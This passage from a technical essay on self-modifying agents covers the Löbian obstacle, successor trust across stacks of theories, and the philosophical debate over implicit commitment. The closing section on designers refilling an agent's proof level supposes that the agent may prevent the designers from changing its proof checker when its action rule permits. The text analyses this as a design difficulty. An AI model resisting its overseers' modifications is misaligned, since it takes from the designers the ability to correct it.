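An endless sequence of theories does not by itself give an endless line of agents. Fallenstein connected the two for plain consistency, which is enough when the goal has one block of quantifiers, like "the reactor never overheats". With 1-consistency, the same reasoning would cover goals with two blocks, such as answering every alarm. So logic does not limit every endless sequence to goals whose failure shows up at some finite time. But nobody has built an agent from the 1-consistency result, and such an agent could fail as in the procrastination paradox, where each agent leaves a button for its successor to press and it is never pressed.

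Suppose each agent in such a line has a time limit and presses the button unless it proves in time that waiting is just as good. If every agent found its proof, nobody would ever press the button. Yet $W_0$ would prove that someone presses it, and a 1-consistent theory can prove this only if it is true. So at least one agent fails to find its proof in time and presses the button.

In the sequence over PA, an agent can't use the axiom about its successor until it has confirmed that the axiom belongs to its theory, which requires completing the searches described above. The length of these searches grows faster than any computable function that S can prove has a value for every input. If such a function sets the agents' time limits, those limits eventually become too short. The agent that fails to finish the searches does the right thing with the button, but running out of time would also make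 it turn down a good successor.

Christiano and Fallenstein's sequence has a milder version of this problem. An agent at index n only has to verify that n does not encode a contradiction in ZFC, and a program can do that in time that grows modestly with the length of n. The weaker form of trust may therefore be better in practice, unless the agent's goal requires more.

### Sequences that no program can list

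Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether the theorem about 2-consistency still holds for sequences slightly beyond the reach of a computer. An example is a sequence that a machine could produce with an oracle for the halting problem, which reports whether any given program eventually stops. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how one presents the sequence.

A formula can define the sequence by specifying the axioms of the nth theory or by giving the code number of a program that lists them. For computable sequences the choice makes no difference, because every theory in the sequence can prove which theory comes next. If the definition is more complicated, $W_n$ may be unable to prove which theory the formula picks out. It might then prove that the next theory, whatever it is, is 2-consistent, without proving that the specific program that comes next lists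 a 2-consistent theory.

In the usual notation, a $\Pi_k$ formula has k alternating blocks of quantifiers and begins with "for every", while a $\Sigma_k$ formula begins with "there is". For theories that contain PA and any m from 2 upwards, the results are:

| What the formula defines, and what $W_n$ proves m-consistent | Endless sequence exists | No endless sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms; the theory that the formula defines | With a $\Pi_{m-1}$ formula | With a $\Sigma_{m-1}$ formula |
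| Programs; whichever program the formula picks out | With a $\Pi_m$ formula | With a $\Sigma_m$ formula |
| Programs; the actual next program | No existence result | With a $\Sigma_m$ formula |

Both results against endless sequences of programs assume that each theory can prove that there is a next program.

For 2-consistency, the first row of the table allows a $\Pi_1$ formula, and a machine with the halting oracle can decide whether a sentence satisfies one. So for sequences of axioms, the answer to Montalbán and Shavrukov's question is that such a machine can compute an endless sequence. It cannot do so for sequences of programs, because any sequence of code numbers it could print has a $\Sigma_2$ definition, and the table rules out endless sequences with $\Sigma_2$ definitions.

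The last row is closest to an agent's situation, because a parent reads its successor's source code and has to prove something about that very program. Knowing that the successor is trustworthy under some description doesn't help the parent if it can't tell whether the code fits that description.

The limit is much stricter for sound theories with full trust. Each theory then proves the next one m-consistent for every m, so one can choose m to match the complexity of any formula that defines the sequence. No formula of arithmetic can therefore define an endless sequence of such theories. The assumption about a next program does not weaken this result, since one can add to every theory the true statement that the sequence never stops, and each theory will still trust the next.

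### Whether a non-computable sequence could matter to a machine

Yudkowsky's note "The Procrastination Paradox", which MIRI released in 2013 together with a note by Fallenstein, argues that there is no infinite list of true theories in which each trusts the next. In 2014 a reader pointed out to Fallenstein that the argument assumes arithmetic can define the list. The reader saw no reason why this should hold in general, though it would have to hold for any list an AI could use. Fallenstein accepted the correction.

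Over PA, such lists do exist. Some computable orderings contain endless descending sequences, but only ones so complicated that no program could compute them, even if it could look up which sentences of arithmetic are true. Build a stack along such an ordering, with each theory adding the soundness schemas of all the theories below it:

1. Suppose that one of the theories is unsound. Then one of its soundness schemas must be false, so some theory lower in the ordering is unsound too.
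2. A program that could look up arithmetical truths would be able to find that lower theory, by searching for a false theorem. It could then find a still lower one, and so on.
3. The program would thereby compute an endless descending sequence in the ordering, which is impossible. So all the theories are sound.
4. Any endless descending sequence in the ordering now gives an endless list of sound theories, each of which fully trusts the next.

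The same construction fails over ACA₀. There, the soundness schema for formulas about sets would let the theories prove that the ordering has no infinite descending sequence, but it has one.

A machine can't use the list over PA. Every theory on it has axioms that a program can recognise, and each parent could approve the successor that the list specifies. But the agents would have to keep choosing the right successor to stay on the list, and no program can make all those choices. In a computable world, a line of agents that descends through this ordering ends, although the ordering itself has infinite descending sequences.

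The reader also told Fallenstein that even a computable sequence was pointless, because one can always merge its theories into a single theory. Fallenstein answered that $W_0$ already is that single theory, since it proves everything the later ones prove. That is no reason to use $W_0$ for everything. If one should always use the stronger theory, one should never use any sound theory, because adding the statement that it is consistent always gives a stronger one. An agent that reasons in $W_0$ has a use for $W_1$ because it can build a successor that reasons in $W_1$ but not one that reasons in $W_0$. The reader replied that the objection had been about non-computable sequences, which neither an AI nor a person could use in practice.

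## Whether an agent could raise its own level again

An agent that has come down to level 0 cannot move back up to level 7 under its rule of action. $T_7$ contains $T_0$, so by Löb's theorem the agent cannot prove $T_7$ sound. It cannot move up even a single level, for the same reason.

An agent can't regain a level by planning the increase in advance. Suppose an agent at level 7 wants a successor that reasons in $T_6$ today and switches to $T_7$ tomorrow. The parent has to prove that the whole plan is acceptable, including what the successor does tomorrow, and that requires the soundness schema of $T_7$, which the parent lacks. Keeping the old proof checker doesn't help either, because an agent at level 6 can remember every axiom of $T_7$ and still be unable to prove that those axioms are true.

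### Accepting a theory and accepting its soundness

People who accept PA usually also accept that PA is consistent, although PA doesn't prove it. Feferman wrote in a 1991 paper that Gödel's theorems point to ever larger systems whose acceptability is "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory", and that soundness schemas lead from one to the next. Halbach states the idea as the implicit commitment thesis: anyone who accepts a theory is committed to accepting statements that express its soundness, and can repeat the step.

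This allows an agent to climb the stack one level at a time, since whoever accepts $T_0$ is committed to $T_1$, then to $T_2$, and so on. An agent that reasoned this way would get from level 0 to level 7 in seven steps, and could then keep going.

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) supports the thesis with an argument from certainty. Suppose someone has no mathematical grounds for doubting a theory's axioms. To doubt "if the theory proves φ, then φ", they would need a plausible situation in which φ follows from the axioms but is false. At least one axiom would also be false in that situation, so they would have grounds for doubting the axioms after all.

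Brauer defends only the schema for single sentences and stays neutral about the one with a variable. That isn't enough for an agent in the stack, which has to trust its successor's proofs about all actions at once. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, do reach the schema with a variable, refining an argument from *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022). They assume two principles:

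- **Invariance.** If a weak arithmetic proves that a fast program can turn every proof in one theory into a proof of the same theorem in another, then the commitments of the first theory are among those of the second.
- **Reflection.** If the weak arithmetic proves that A(n) is an axiom of a theory for every number n, then accepting the theory commits one to "A(n) for every n".

For PA, the argument runs as follows.

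1. Take any formula φ and consider the sentences "if p codes a PA proof of φ(k), then φ(k)", one for each pair of numbers p and k. PA proves every one of them. It can check whether p codes such a proof. If so, PA can use that proof to obtain φ(k), and if not, there is nothing to show.
2. Adding all these sentences to PA as axioms therefore yields no new theorems, and a fast program can translate the proofs back. By invariance, the longer list of axioms brings no commitments that PA didn't already have.
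3. By reflection, the longer list commits one to the general statement about all p and k, which is an instance of PA's soundness schema.

An agent that reasons in PA can follow the first two steps up to the point where they mention commitments, but it has no rule for the third. Łełyk and Nicolai point out that if commitments had to satisfy only one of the two principles, accepting PA would not have to commit anyone to a new theorem of arithmetic. Someone who resists the conclusion will probably reject reflection, since it turns a fact about a list of axioms into a general claim about numbers. When Łełyk and Nicolai repeat the whole process, it justifies at least every level below $\omega^2$, and they conjecture that it justifies every level below $\omega^\omega$.

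Cezary Cieśliński, in *Minimalism and the generalisation problem*, also tries to explain the step up, using a formal notion of "believability" to show why someone who accepts a simple theory of truth should also accept general statements that the theory can't prove. Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, favour this approach over its main competitors, but argue that it doesn't yet support Cieśliński's further claim that truth is an epistemically light notion. They also separate two readings of "commitment": accepting a theory could oblige a person to accept its soundness, or merely entitle them to. An agent under the obligation would have to keep adding levels forever, while an agent with the entitlement could stop whenever it had enough.

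### Weaver's argument against any fixed limit

Nik Weaver came to a similar view through predicativism, the position that mathematicians may use only sets they can build from below. Feferman and Kurt Schütte had independently argued that predicative reasoning reaches every ordinal below one called $\Gamma_0$, which is far larger than $\varepsilon_0$, but not $\Gamma_0$ itself. In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005), Weaver objects to drawing any such line. He argues that if we can show that a rational actor A would accept every statement in some set, "then A should see this too". A could then go beyond the set, for instance by asserting that it is consistent, so the set never contained everything A would accept. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff quote this passage in their 2013 paper.

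Weaver allows some exceptions. A finitist may not recognise an infinite set of statements as legitimate, and some languages can't express consistency. The actor might also see that it would accept each statement but still be unable to accept them all, though Weaver finds it hard to imagine plausible beliefs that would cause this. An agent that acts only on proofs in T is in this position about the consistency of T, which is why it lacks reflectively coherent quantified belief.

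A cleverer program would face the same limit. A computer can list every statement a program will ever accept, whatever rules the program follows. If those statements are consistent, closed under logical deduction and include ordinary arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem they do not include the statement that the list is consistent. So no machine can fully meet Weaver's standard, though the argument is still a good reason to regard any particular stopping point as arbitrary.

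Defenders of the limit replied that a predicativist can accept each step only on reaching it. On Weaver's reading, Georg Kreisel held that each proof uses sets which earlier steps have shown to exist, so nobody can accept the whole sequence in advance. Weaver answers that this would keep the predicativist from reaching even the first infinite level, which requires a general argument about all the finite ones. Feferman made a similar reply about a later system, saying that a predicativist can recognise its axioms as correct only as they are generated. Weaver thinks accepting the procedure that generates them is enough.

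The dispute depends on the difference between a rule and an axiom. The rule allows a predicativist who has proved that a notation is genuine to believe whatever the theory at that level proves. The axiom states, for all notations at once, that if a notation is genuine, then whatever the theory at its level proves is true. A predicativist can reach every ordinal below $\Gamma_0$ with the rule, and $\Gamma_0$ itself with the axiom. Weaver sees no reason why anyone should accept every use of the rule and reject the axiom. Weaver seems right about people, but accepting the axiom only produces a stronger theory, which again can't prove its own soundness. In *Predicative well-ordering* (2018), Weaver still holds that predicativists can get past $\Gamma_0$, but suspects that their exact limit may not be a well-defined concept.

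### Reasons to stop at one theory

Walter Dean argued in 2014 that some people can accept a theory and properly refuse to go further. He calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent reason for accepting it that doesn't oblige anyone to accept statements it can't prove. There are two main examples.

William Tait's finitist thinks of numbers as finite sequences and accepts only functions built up by repeating simple operations. The finitist accepts each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, but would need the general notion of a function to see that the whole theory is correct, and finitism doesn't include that notion. Nicolai and Piazza (2019) explain in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* that even for a weaker theory than the finitist's, the soundness schema is equivalent to the full induction of PA. The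 thesis would therefore commit the finitist to principles that finitism rejects.

Daniel Isaacson holds that PA contains just the truths one can see from understanding the natural numbers. Goodstein's theorem and the statement that PA is consistent are true, but seeing this takes further concepts, such as provability or infinite sets.

Brauer replies that the thesis applies only to someone who can recognise a description of the whole theory as a description of what they accept, and the finitist can't. Isaacson's view does refute the thesis for a creature that grasps the numbers but lacks the concept of proof, though not for people, who can acquire that concept. Neither example fits an agent in the stack very well, since such an agent can read its own proof checker and reason about proofs. Dean's point that the commitments depend on one's reasons for accepting the theory does apply to the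 agent. If its designers simply installed PA, it has no reasons of its own, so it is unclear what its acceptance could commit it to.

Nicolai and Piazza propose a compromise in which everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a fixed "semantic core", which includes the claim that the theory's axioms are true, while any further commitments vary with the person's reasons for accepting it. But the core proves no new statements about numbers, as Brauer notes, so it wouldn't raise an agent's level.

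Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is a "delusion" that arises when people quickly add a theory of truth or a structure in which the axioms hold, piece together an informal soundness proof, and forget that they added anything. Halbach also gives an example in which climbing leads to inconsistency. It starts from PA with axioms about how truth behaves under "not", "and" and "for every", including for sentences that themselves mention truth. These axioms prove no new arithmetic statements. Each round then adds the statement that everything provable so far is true. After any finite number of rounds, the theory still proves only true statements about numbers, but one round beyond all the finite ones, it is inconsistent. This can't happen to a stack over PA in the language of arithmetic, because every level is sound.

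### An upward step as a built-in rule

Designers who accept the thesis could build it into the agent. Besides acting on proofs, an agent at any finite level n could then move to level n + 1 without proving anything. The literature on implicit commitment is about people, and nobody seems to have analysed such an agent, but its behaviour follows from the definitions. If the base theory is sound, the agent still acts only on true theorems, so moving up a level does no harm by itself, but it does create a difficulty with approvals.

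Suppose the code that the agents read includes a rule that lets them raise their level. An agent at level 7 considers a successor at level 6 with the same rule. The successor may raise itself to level 7 or higher and act on what it proves there, so the parent runs into the Löbian obstacle again. It rejects the successor, although it would have approved one at level 6 without the rule. The agent can still raise itself to level one million and then build successors without the rule, but this gives it no more than starting at level ω and choosing a number.

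Capping the level an agent can climb to doesn't prevent the descent. A parent at level 7 can approve a successor that may climb no higher than level 5. But the successor can act on any theorem of $T_5$, so it is in effect at level 5 from the start. Any successor it approves must have a lower cap, so the caps decrease with each successor, as the levels did.

The agents could approve each other as before if they couldn't prove that any of them will move up a level. To ensure this, the designers would have to put the upward step outside the agents' code. Fallenstein and Soares's model allows for this through $p_*$, the probability that something interferes and the successor doesn't run as programmed. A parent can treat a climb as such interference if it can prove enough about $u_*$, the expected utility in that case, without trusting its own theory. An agent at level 0 may then be raised back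 to level 7 and use the seven new levels, but it could not have planned on them. At level 1 it would still have rejected a plan that needed two more self-modifications. The agent is much like Kreisel's predicativist, who can take each step in turn but can't approve the sequence beforehand.

### Refilling from outside

The designers could also raise the agent's level themselves. They believe every level is sound, so they can stop an agent at level 0, change the number in its proof checker to 7 and restart it, as often as they like.

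For the designers to raise the agent's level, they must still be there and must be able to find the proof checker in a program that has rewritten itself many times. They must also be right about the higher levels, which for a stack over ZFC takes an assumption like Fallenstein and Soares's inaccessible cardinal. Finally, the agent must let them make the change. It won't ask them to, because it can't prove that it would do only what is fine after its level was raised. If it can prove that stopping the designers is at least as good as its fallback, its rule of action allows it to stop them.

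A refill that the agent can predict causes the same problem as a rule in its code. Suppose an agent at level 7 can prove that the designers will restore its line to level 7 next year. Whether a level-6 successor is fine then depends partly on what the restored agent does, and the level-7 agent can't prove that the restored agent's actions will be fine. The designers could avoid the problem by giving each agent a goal that ends on the day of the refill, such as leaving the world in a state that a program can check. Seven levels then only have to last until that day. But the agent has no reason to prepare for anything later unless the designers include that preparation in the check.
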